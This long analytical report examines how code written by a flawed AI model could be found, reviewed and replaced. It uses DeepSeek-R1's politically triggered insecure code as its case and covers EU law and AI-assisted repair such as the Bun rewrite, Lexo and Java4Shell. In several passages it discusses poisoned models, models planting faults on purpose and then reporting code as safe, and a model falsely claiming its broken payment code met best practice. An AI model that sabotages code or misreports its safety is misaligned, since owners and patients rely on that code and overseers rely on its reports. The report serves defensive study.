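The flaws in DeepSeek-R1's code took months to discover. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in an AI incident database, dates from September, eight months after the model's release, and CrowdStrike published its full method in November. Even then, nobody had the job of declaring the model flawed. CVE numbers only identify individual vulnerabilities, and there is no agreed error rate at which a model should be recalled. With a limit of 20%, DeepSeek-R1 would have passed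 under ordinary instructions and failed under the instruction about Tibet. Under European Union rules, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do it and request access to the model.

A company can stop using a model before there is a verdict on it, because switching to another model costs much less than replacing old code. Zentera suggests that a company should be able to stop all use within 15 minutes of deciding to, though this is Zentera's own target, not an industry standard. Staff should then save the model's records before they rebuild anything, since those records may be the only evidence of what the model wrote.

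### Which versions, and since when?

Apache could list the versions of Log4j that had the flaw, but a model's name is less precise than a version number. "DeepSeek-R1" can mean the full model or one of several smaller "distilled" models, which DeepSeek made by training existing models on the full model's answers. CrowdStrike also tested one of the smaller models, which often showed an even stronger bias than the full model. A company that recorded only "R1" could not tell which model had written its code.

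Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, compress it or train it further, and share the result. Zentera therefore advises companies to identify each model by a hash of its files and to record the models derived from it. Researchers used hashes in a similar way to search for copied source code.

How people used the model also matters. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 directly, without any extra controls that DeepSeek's app or online service might have added, so the error rate for code written through the app could differ. A useful recall notice would have to name the versions, the ways of using them and, if possible, the instructions that made the fault more likely.

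Finding out when the fault began can save a lot of work. Suppose the booking company's model had an earlier version, which wrote 100,000 of the 300,000 lines. If testers can still run that version and show that it didn't have the fault, the company can limit its check to the other 200,000. If the model's developer has deleted the old version, nobody can test it, and the company may have to check all 300,000.

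### Finding the code

Someone looking for a flawed package can search for its name and version, but to find a model's code, the booking company has to rely on its records of who wrote what. Label coverage is the share of a model's code that such records identify. If the company's project history credits the model with 120,000 of the 200,000 lines it wrote, label coverage is 60%.

In practice, the company would know about only the 120,000 lines. The other 80,000 might come from tools that leave no mark, or from developers who pasted them from a chat window. The company could estimate how many of these lines there are by asking developers about a random sample of unlabelled changes, if the developers who made them still work there and remember.

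European law does not fill this gap. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. But the European Commission (2026) excluded source code from the requirement in guidelines issued the same month, as the law firms Stephenson Harwood and Reed Smith both report.

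Another law firm, William Fry, explains that the Commission regards source code as a technical output, which is unlikely to mislead people the way an article or a photograph could. Comments inside the code are probably exempt too, but separate documentation is not, so the booking program's manual might need a mark even though the program does not. The mark would only have to show that AI generated the text, not which model did.

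Even with perfect labels, a recall of code from a model like DeepSeek-R1 would miss most of the vulnerable programs if it covered only those written under politically sensitive instructions, and it could be limited that way only if someone had kept the instructions. Suppose the model wrote 100,000 programs, 1,000 of them under instructions as harmful as the one about Tibet. At CrowdStrike's rates, 272 of those 1,000 would be vulnerable, 82 more than usual, as would 18,810 of the other 99,000. The limited recall would find less than 2% of the vulnerable programs. CrowdStrike chose tasks in which security mattered, so the rates for everyday code are probably different, but the instructions would still be a poor guide to where most of the faults are.

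### Checking the dangerous code first

A CVE announcement usually comes with a severity score, because every copy of the affected software has the same flaw. In a recall, nobody yet knows what is wrong with a particular piece of code, so the owner has to rank it by how much harm a fault could do. Owners could still use two of CISA's criteria for urgent patching, exposure to the internet and the control an attacker would gain, but the other two require a known flaw.

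The booking company's most dangerous code logs people in, accepts uploaded photos, takes payments and displays patients' records. Suppose this code is 15,000 lines long and was written by several people and more than one model. Checking all of it would be quicker than working out who wrote each line, and would also catch any unlabelled code from the flawed model. If a reviewer can check 200 lines an hour, this would take 75 hours, or about two weeks of full-time work. Checking all 200,000 lines from the flawed model would take 1,000 hours, or about six months, even if the company could find them.

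Ranking would make a recall much more manageable, but reviewers would still need to look beyond individual functions. CrowdStrike also asked DeepSeek-R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. The site had a sign-up form, stored passwords securely and included a page for managing users' accounts. But it didn't check whether visitors were logged in, so anyone could open every page, including the account management page. A reviewer who looked only at how the site stored passwords would have missed this flaw.

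The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe vulnerabilities every time. In 35% of the versions, the passwords were poorly protected or unprotected. When they asked for a football fan club's website instead, the faults were much milder.

### Inspecting or replacing it

In a recall of one model's code, owners would need to decide separately whether to keep, correct, rewrite or remove each piece, whereas almost everyone with a vulnerable copy of Log4j 2 could install the same new version.

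Much of the code is probably sound, so rewriting all of it may not be the safest choice. Even DeepSeek-R1 wrote acceptable programs 81% of the time under ordinary instructions. Suppose an owner has 100 of its programs, 19 of them vulnerable, and whoever rewrites them makes a security mistake in one program out of ten. Rewriting all 100 would leave about ten vulnerable.

The owner could instead have reviewers check the programs first. If the reviewers correctly judge 90% of the sound programs and 90% of the vulnerable ones, they will miss about two of the 19 vulnerable programs and send about 25 programs for rewriting, including eight sound ones. Two or three of the rewritten programs will have new mistakes. The owner will then have four or five vulnerable programs in total, with a quarter as much rewriting.

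A person checked 85 verdicts from the grading model that CrowdStrike used, and 91% were correct. That is accurate enough for comparing one set of instructions with another, but an owner who used the model to check 1,000 programs would get about 90 wrong answers.

Reviewers would also have to look for more than one kind of fault. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, DeepSeek-R1 wrote payment software for a financial institution in Tibet. It put secret values directly in the code, handled users' data unsafely and produced a program that wasn't valid PHP. It also told the user that the program followed PayPal's best practices. A rule that finds secret values in code would miss the fault in the website that never checked who was logged in, because that fault was a missing check.

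Rewriting the code requires a reliable description of what it should do. The booking company might use its automatic tests as that description, but the flawed model may have written those too. If the model got the clinics' cancellation rules wrong in both the code and the tests, code that follows the wrong rules could still pass.

All of this assumes that the faults are careless, so a competent reviewer can recognise them. If somebody had poisoned the model's training data, finding the faulty code linked to one known cue would not rule out faults linked to another. If the model had placed faults deliberately, an inspection that found none could not show that its code was safe. However, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's view that the risk of catastrophe from such behaviour by Claude Opus 4.6 is "very low but not negligible".

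### Putting the new code into use

The company can update the main program on its own servers, and all 300 clinics will have the corrected version at once. That part of a recall could be much easier than the response to Log4Shell. The reception programs will take longer to update, because each clinic has to install the new version, and some computers may be switched off or no longer accept updates.

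Confirming that the recall is complete would be harder, because no scan like the one for Heartbleed can show that a booking program is free of one model's code. The company would need to list every piece of code it had checked, with the decision and the date, and compare that list with the programs it is running. It would also have to check its backups and project templates for the old code.

Zentera recommends keeping the hash of a withdrawn model so that a company can detect if somebody starts using the model again. The hash would not help the company detect a developer who reuses an old function the model wrote, with small changes.

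### How much would remain after a year?

Missing labels could limit a recall more than slow repairs. A simple formula gives the share of a flawed model's code that is still in use and unchecked after a time *t*:

R(*t*) = *c* × 2^(−*t*/*h*₁) + (1 − *c*) × 2^(−*t*/*h*₂)

Here *c* is label coverage. Owners check or replace half of the remaining labelled code in each period *h*₁. They can't find the unlabelled code, so only ordinary turnover removes it, with a half-life of *h*₂.

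The booking company's coverage is 60%, so *c* is 0.6. Suppose *h*₁ is 87 days, the median Moody's found for exploited flaws, and *h*₂ is three years, a rough estimate from how often developers change agents' code. After a year, the labelled code contributes 0.6 × 0.055, or about 3%, and the unlabelled code contributes 0.4 × 0.794, or about 32%. The table shows what happens if owners work twice as fast, have better records, or both.

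| | Labelled code left | Unlabelled code left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% coverage, 87 days | 3% | 32% | 35% |
| 60% coverage, 43.5 days | less than 1% | 32% | 32% |
| 90% coverage, 87 days | 5% | 8% | 13% |
| 90% coverage, 43.5 days | less than 1% | 8% | 8% |

Working twice as fast hardly helps at 60% coverage, because nobody can find nine tenths of the remaining code, but it helps more at 90% coverage. A company can improve its coverage only in advance, by recording which model writes each change.

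These results are probably optimistic. The 87-day figure comes from large organisations dealing with flaws that already had a name and usually a patch, whereas each piece of a model's code would need its own inspection. The formula also holds only if owners eventually deal with all the labelled code. If they never dealt with 9% of it, the share at which Qualys's curve flattened, about 40% of the model's code would remain after a year instead of 35%.

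The three-year half-life is uncertain, and it counts an edited line as gone even if the flaw remains. The formula also assumes that the labels are correct, the replacement code is sound and everyone has stopped using the flawed model. It ignores turnover in the labelled code, which makes the result slightly too high.

The formula also counts every line equally, so it may overstate the remaining danger. Suppose 80% of the possible harm lies in logins, payments and other dangerous functions, and the owner checks all of these in the first month, labelled or not. If 35% of the other code is still unchecked after a year, 7% of the possible harm remains (0.35 × 0.2), as long as the reviewers found the faults in the dangerous functions.

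### Could anyone order a recall?

The booking company can order its own staff to do this work, but other companies would have to do it only if the law required them to. Three recent EU laws are relevant, but none of them requires anyone to find the code that a particular model wrote.

*Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as any measure to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. It defines withdrawal as preventing a system in the supply chain from being offered on the market. Both apply to the AI system, not its output. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, so an ordinary booking program written entirely by a model isn't an AI system.

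*Article 93* allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The July amendment also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, the power to withdraw or recall certain AI systems. The same amendment postponed most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. The Commission's powers could stop a flawed model from writing more code, but the clinics' program would keep running unchanged.

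The AI Office can also order companies it supervises to keep data and documents it needs to check their compliance with the Act. Such an order might preserve records of what a model wrote, but the company would be keeping them for the AI Office and would have no duty to help its customers search them.

The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, comes closer. It places duties on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. A manufacturer with reason to believe that a product doesn't meet the security requirements must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. The Act makes no exception for code that a model wrote. A credible report that a model often writes insecure code might give manufacturers that used the model such a reason, but this is untested, because most of the Act applies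 only from 11 December 2027.

Under the same Act, national authorities can restrict, withdraw or recall a product themselves if its manufacturer fails to act (European Union, 2024). *Article 57* lets them require measures even for a product that meets all the rules, if it presents a significant cybersecurity risk and also endangers, for example, people's health or safety (European Union, 2024).

The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), manufacturers must report a vulnerability that attackers are using within 24 hours and give more details within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. These duties also cover products sold before the rest of the Act applies. Manufacturers must also tell affected users.

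The booking company's reception program would be a product under the Act. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), which describes the Commission's July guidance, the main program on the company's servers would count as part of that product if the reception program needs it to work. The service would normally be outside the Act if the clinics used only a website. A program that a clinic's developer had written for that clinic alone would also normally be outside it. Much of the code in a recall could be in websites and internal programs like these.

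The guidance isn't legally binding, but it makes large repairs easier. According to Lewis Silkin, a security update is not a substantial modification, however extensive its technical changes, if it keeps the product's purpose and adds no new cybersecurity risk. A company could therefore rewrite much of the code from the flawed model without repeating the assessment that a new product needs.

The Act is less useful for spreading a warning from one product to the next. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a package must report it to the package's maintainer, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, and the maintainer can then publish a patch for everyone. Code that a model wrote for the booking company has no outside maintainer. The company would probably have to treat it as its own code, and nothing in the Act clearly requires it to tell the model's developer or the developer's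 other customers. The EU's cybersecurity agency might notice a pattern in the reports it receives, but manufacturers don't have to state which model wrote the code.

### Who would pay?

The new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. According to the European Parliament, it covers damage that defective products cause to people, not companies, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to include it in national law.

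The European Union's directive treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it online, but excludes "the mere source code of software", which it classes as information. If a defect in the running booking program caused damage the directive covers, a patient could claim compensation without proving the booking company had been careless. The company could not use the directive to recover the cost of checking 200,000 lines.

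The directive also treats AI systems as products, according to a summary by IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals. The patient might therefore try to claim compensation from the model's developer by arguing that the model itself was defective. The patient would probably have to show that the model's defect caused the damage, even though the booking company chose to use the code and may have changed it. A successful claim would compensate only that patient and would not require anyone to look for the same fault in other programs.

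The owner of the code would therefore usually pay for a recall, unless its contract with the model's developer says otherwise. The cost could be high, given how much staff time even Log4Shell took. The developer might choose to help, to protect its reputation and keep its customers. It could save those customers a lot of work by searching its records for code it had supplied to them.

Public projects run by volunteers would have the most trouble paying for repairs. The Cyber Resilience Act generally doesn't cover free software shared without a commercial purpose, and Orrick notes that contributors who don't control a project's releases aren't responsible for the project. But a manufacturer that uses a free package in its product must deal with any vulnerability it finds there and share any fix it writes with the package's maintainer. Companies could therefore pay for repairs to some of the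 public code that a flawed model wrote, as long as the package still has a maintainer to accept them.

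## Can AI remove flawed code faster than people have?

Much of the delay in past repairs came from a shortage of people, both volunteers to maintain Log4j and security staff to patch it. AI agents can work day and night, and a company can run hundreds of them at once. If labour was the main obstacle, past repair times overstate how long a code recall would take with AI agents, and one that would have taken people years might take weeks.

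AI did some work in 2026 fast enough to make it plausible that it could remove flawed code faster than people have. But AI also found flaws that year much faster than people fixed them. The patch for one of these, a Java flaw called Java4Shell, still had to pass through distributors and manufacturers before it reached users.

### Rewriting a whole program

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of its code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. Engineer's Codex reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) that one engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work. The engineer said the AI cost about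 $120,000 and estimated that a team would once have needed a year or two.

The hypothetical booking company has 200,000 lines of code written by a flawed model. At Bun's pace of nearly 49,000 lines a day, the company could replace them in about four days. At GitHub's pace, the work would take almost four weeks and cost about $30,000 in AI fees. One person would need about six months just to read the old code.

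Rewriting is easier than most programming because a working version already exists. An engineer can give the old and new versions the same input and compare the results. An agent can repeat that comparison thousands of times without asking anyone what the program is for. Bun suits this method particularly well because a test written in JavaScript runs on either version. When the results differ, someone who knows the program can decide which is right.

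In a recall, the old version may itself be flawed, so a rewrite that matches it may be flawed too. Suppose the flawed model wrote a booking program that doesn't check who is logged in before showing a patient's record. The program shows the record to anyone, and a faithful rewrite would do the same and pass every comparison with the original. Changing the language can remove some flaws, since Rust prevents most memory errors like the one behind Heartbleed, but it can't add an access rule that nobody wrote down.

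### Rebuilding a package from its behaviour

Hidden code that does harm in the background is a different problem, because the program's visible results may be correct. *Lexo* (Lamprou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rebuilds a package from those results without copying any of its code.

Lexo first gives a language model the source code of each function, and the model generates inputs that would exercise it. Lexo runs the original package on those inputs in an isolated environment and records the outputs. If some lines of code have not run, the model generates more inputs, for up to three rounds. Lexo then gives the recorded inputs and outputs, along with the package's name but not the source code, to a separate instance of a language model. That instance describes a method that would produce the same outputs and writes a program that uses it. Lexo checks the program against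 the recorded examples, allows three rounds of corrections by default, and stops if the results still don't match.

The researchers tried this on flatmap-stream, a JavaScript package that attackers had used to steal from people's Bitcoin wallets. The theft code ran only inside one wallet program, and only when it was connected to the real Bitcoin network. Otherwise, the package worked normally. Lexo collected 13 examples, which ran 74% of the code and never triggered the theft. The rebuilt version had no theft code and passed all five tests for event-stream, the larger package that used it. The process took a little over ten minutes and cost $0.10.

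Asking a model to clean up the source code directly was less reliable. GPT-4o removed the theft code from the original package, but when the researchers renamed that code and surrounded it with safety checks, GPT-4o copied it into the new version.

Lexo rebuilt 86 of 147 packages correctly, according to the developers' tests and the researchers' inspection. The average rebuild took 30 minutes and cost less than $0.10. Lexo detected that the other 61 were beyond its abilities and did not rebuild them. That is much safer than producing faulty replacements, but it would leave people to handle four packages in ten.

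Lexo works on packages that don't depend on others, and it records only what a function returns. It could rebuild a function that calculates a patient's bill, but not one that saves an appointment in a database or sends a reminder, because those actions aren't part of the returned value. Much of what an ordinary business program does consists of such actions.

The method also relies on the original's visible behaviour being correct. Suppose the booking program has a function that checks whether somebody may open a patient's record, and the flawed model wrote it so that it always answers yes. Lexo would record only yeses and build a new function that does the same. It could also lose a useful feature, such as a discount that applies only on 29 February, if none of the inputs tested it. Lexo is therefore better suited to removing code that secretly steals than to fixing the careless mistakes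 that models are known to make.

### An hour to find, five months to fix

Java programs need a runtime, the software that carries out their instructions. Amazon, Microsoft, Red Hat and others base theirs on the free OpenJDK, which includes a decoder for Base64, a common way of writing passwords, files and other data as plain text. *JDK 8268276*, OpenJDK's record of the change, shows that its developers copied a faster decoder for certain Intel and AMD processors from a newer version of Java into Java 17.

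Certain malformed input made the faster decoder write past the end of the memory set aside for its result. This usually crashed the program, but a skilled attacker could use it to take over the server. *Java4Shell* (2026), by Calif, the security firm that publicised the flaw, lists programs that the firm's researchers could take over without a password, including the project tracker Jira and the login system Keycloak. According to Otto's *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (2026), Calif's Quang Luong found the flaw in about an hour with OpenAI's Codex, for less than $200. He needed two more hours to write a working attack.

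The main dates come from GreyNoise's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938) Activity 2026* (2026) and CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 January 2023 | The flawed decoder reached Java 17 |
| 9 June 2026 | A user publicly reported unexplained crashes |
| 8 September 2026 | A developer traced the crashes to their cause |
| 24 October 2026 | Calif reported the flaw to Oracle |
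| 17 November 2026 | Oracle and OpenJDK released fixes |

People took three months to trace the crashes to the decoder, so an hour's search is impressive. Yet the flaw had been in Java 17 for nearly four years when the fix came out, 161 days after the first crash report and 24 days after Calif's report to Oracle. Writing the fix probably took little of those 24 days, because Oracle and OpenJDK also had to prepare and test releases for four versions of Java.

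The fix then had to reach the companies that distribute Java. Eclipse Temurin, a popular free version of Java, and the company BellSoft both had fixed releases a day later, according to *Liberica JDK builds are released* (Voitylov, 2026). Anyone who had installed Java from either could then update it and restart their programs.

But many products come with their own copy of Java. The booking company might include Java 17 in its reception program so that clinics don't have to install it. A clinic could then update every other copy of Java on its computers without updating this one. It would have to wait for the booking company to publish a new release, and the company would have to wait for its Java distributor. Kovacs reported that on 19 November, Cisco, Red Hat and others were still working on fixes. CrowdSec considers Java4Shell harder to fix than Log4Shell because there is no single file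 to replace.

### Copies that inventories missed

According to *CISA warns of 'Java4Shell,' an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026), CISA told organisations to check their inventories for affected copies of Java, including those inside other companies' products. Many inventories lacked this information. A project's files list the packages it uses, but the Java runtime usually comes separately, with the server's operating system or inside a finished product.

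Foojay's *Java4Shell* (2026), an article on a website for Java developers, divides the owner's search into four questions: which Java runtime is present, whether it contains the flawed decoder, whether the computer's processor uses that decoder, and whether an attacker's data can reach it. Ordinary scanners check only the first one or two, and their results may not make this obvious.

The processor matters because the same program file can be safe on one computer and open to attack on another, as Foojay's *Java4Shell From the JVM Side* (2026) points out. If the booking company moved its program from an old server to a rented one with a newer processor, the program could become vulnerable without any change to the software. An inventory that lists only software would not show the new risk.

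Published figures don't yet show how many copies of Java have the patch. The closest evidence is a survey of 300 US security leaders by Azul, which distributes Java and sells support for it. Foojay's *What Java4Shell Teaches About Patching Java at AI Speed* (2026), an article by an Azul employee, reports that only 19% of respondents kept at least 90% of their production Java runtimes on the latest security patch. Azul benefits if companies worry about this, and the survey covers patching in general. Still, it gives little reason to expect a quick response to Java4Shell, especially since Java teams already had three other runtime updates to install in the previous four weeks.

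Temporary protection spread faster. CrowdSec, which sells security software, had a rule ready for detecting attacks 14 hours after the fix, and 15,041 installations of its software had the rule by 23 November. Schwartz and Bar (2026), in *CVE-2026-114938 OpenJDK RCE (Java4Shell)*, warn that filters on web traffic can't cover every route to the decoder. For anyone who can't patch immediately, they recommend a startup setting that turns off the faster decoder, although it may slow the program down.

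By 30 November CrowdSec had seen no mass exploitation. Attackers have to adapt the attack to each target, which gives owners more time than they had with Log4Shell. It is uncertain how much more, because AI can help attackers adapt it. Schwartz and Bar's company, Wiz, used its own AI system to build a working attack within two hours, before the full details were public.

### More flaws than people can fix

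Java4Shell was one of more than 100,000 flaws published in 2026. The year's total passed that number on 13 November, more than twice the figure for all of 2025 (Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*). *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in June, around 3.5 times the highest monthly number before April. In April, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws, and gave selected companies access to it through Project Glasswing.

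People still have to deal with the flaws that AI finds. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages in November, and Hendrix and Faler cite reporting that links them to hurried patching. The evidence is strongest for the NSA outage, which the director of national intelligence blamed on a software patch, according to The Record. For the others, patching is only a suspected cause. If it was the cause, some owners will now test patches for longer before installing them. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, thought in early November that the flood of patches might have peaked.

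Anthropic publishes figures on the flaws it has reported to open-source projects. The first row comes from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the second from Anthropic (2026).

| Date | Flaws reported | Patched | Share patched | Still unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

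The patched share doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Some of the reports were only weeks old in November, so the patched share will probably rise above 12%. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* counts a flaw as patched once the project corrects its code. As with Log4j, the project's users may not install the correction for years.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and its comparison is misleading. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list, while 629 includes patches from maintainers who never replied. The 37,966 findings also include many that nobody had yet checked or reported, so maintainers could hardly have fixed them.

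Checking the findings is also slow. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% valid, including duplicates and flaws that maintainers did not intend to fix. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and has not reported some confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity. In October it began offering projects a free scanning service that can send unchecked findings to maintainers who agree to receive them.

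Maintainers have had very different experiences with these reports. The main developer of the code-analysis program radare2, pancake, received 372 of them in one email and found no false alarms (*Myths in R2Land*, 2026). He maintains the program alone as a hobby, and its security policy promises to fix known vulnerabilities within 24 hours, which would have meant fixing one about every four minutes. According to VulnCheck, the developers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six as low severity. The other nine were awaiting assessment.

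A smaller scanning project run by Cornelißen did better. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. It checks each finding and includes reproducible evidence before a maintainer sees it. These are Cornelißen's own figures, and Anthropic has reported far more flaws, but the results suggest that maintainers will act on AI-found flaws when they receive a manageable number of good reports.

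### Which steps get shorter

AI has sped up reading code more than any other part of the work. The radare2 reports arrived two weeks after pancake applied for a scan of more than a million lines. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 5,000 hours to read a million lines, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

This speed could remove one of the main obstacles to a recall, which is that owners may not know which code the flawed model wrote. They need to know only if checking everything would take too long. In the earlier estimate, records identified 60% of the model's code, and 35% was still unchecked after a year. If AI instead reviewed every program the booking company knows about, and only 5% of the flawed model's code was somewhere else, such as in a script on an employee's laptop, about 4% would be unchecked after a year, assuming the same ordinary turnover.

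That is a large improvement, but it depends on the reviewer recognising the faults. The radare2 reports came with crash logs and steps to reproduce each problem, so pancake could test them quickly. A booking page that shows patients' records to strangers doesn't crash, so somebody has to know that strangers shouldn't see the records.

AI can also write corrections quickly, as the Bun rewrite suggests, but people still review and release most of them. Firefox's April release fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found, which took more than 100 developers about two months, according to pancake. Calif proposes using AI to delete code that nobody needs, which avoids writing a replacement. Most programs don't need a Base64 decoder that runs at top speed, for example, and would have been safer without one. The booking company could likewise delete the code for a report that no clinic has opened for a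 year. Calif acknowledges that removing code is harder than it sounds, because other parts of the program may depend on it in ways nobody remembers.

The later steps have changed less. In *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026), security experts describe widespread changes since April but uneven progress, and many companies can still take weeks or months to install a patch. Java4Shell's fix took 24 days to release after Calif's report, and Moody's found a median of 87 days to install fixes for exploited flaws. At those speeds, releasing and installing a fix would take 111 days. Releasing it in one day would only reduce the total to 88.

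An AI agent with access to a company's servers could install patches, run tests and restart programs too. This would help most where the delay comes from a lack of staff, and less where a hospital has to wait for a manufacturer to certify a change or where the vulnerable computer isn't on any list. After the November outages, some owners will be reluctant to let an agent change their live systems without a person's approval.

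Owners will have to remove flawed code faster just to keep pace with attackers. Azul's article cites a Google report that attackers have used an AI system to compare a program's code before and after a patch, work out what the patch fixed, and write and run an attack without human help. In a recall, publishing a corrected version of a program could show attackers what to look for in other code written by the same model.

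### When the checker has the same blind spot

All of this assumes that the AI making the repairs is sound. A flawed model repairing its own code could miss its old mistakes or repeat them in the replacement, and a model that had inserted faults deliberately could report that the code was safe.

Using a different model as a precaution helps only if the two models tend to miss different faults. Suppose the booking company's code contains 100 faults, and each of two AI reviewers misses 20 of them. If their misses are unrelated, only about four faults will get past both (100 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if there are 15 faults that neither model can detect, at least those 15 will remain.

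Different models make the same mistakes, such as the path traversal flaw that eight older chatbots kept writing into file servers. Newer models may avoid that flaw, but developers still train them on much of the same public code. Models can also inherit faults from each other, as the smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers seems to have. An owner should therefore choose a checking model from a different developer and, if possible, with different training data. The owner could also plant known faults in some of the code and see which ones each model misses.

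Lexo addresses only part of this problem. The model instance that writes the new package never sees the original code, so it can't copy hidden theft code from it. But Lamprou and colleagues assume the language model can be trusted. A poisoned model could add a fault of its own, and the recorded examples would reveal the fault only if it changed one of their outputs.

Tests are a better safeguard in one respect, because their results don't depend on which model wrote the program. But they cover only the cases that somebody thought of. OpenJDK's record links the faster decoder to another fault, since corrected, that lost data during decoding. So the developers had already repaired a similar decoder and still didn't notice the Java4Shell flaw. Tests are even weaker if the flawed model wrote them.

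A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a program meets a stated requirement in every case, and a small, separate program can check each step. For the Java decoder, the requirement could have been that it never writes outside the memory set aside for its result. A proof that covered the faster version would have ruled out Java4Shell. Even an untrustworthy model could write the proof, because a sound checker would reject a false one.

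A proof would not catch a mistake in the requirements themselves. If the flawed model also wrote the booking program's requirements and left out the rule about who may open a patient's record, a proof could confirm that the program meets those requirements even though anyone can read the records. Someone at the company or one of its clinics would have to notice the missing rule.
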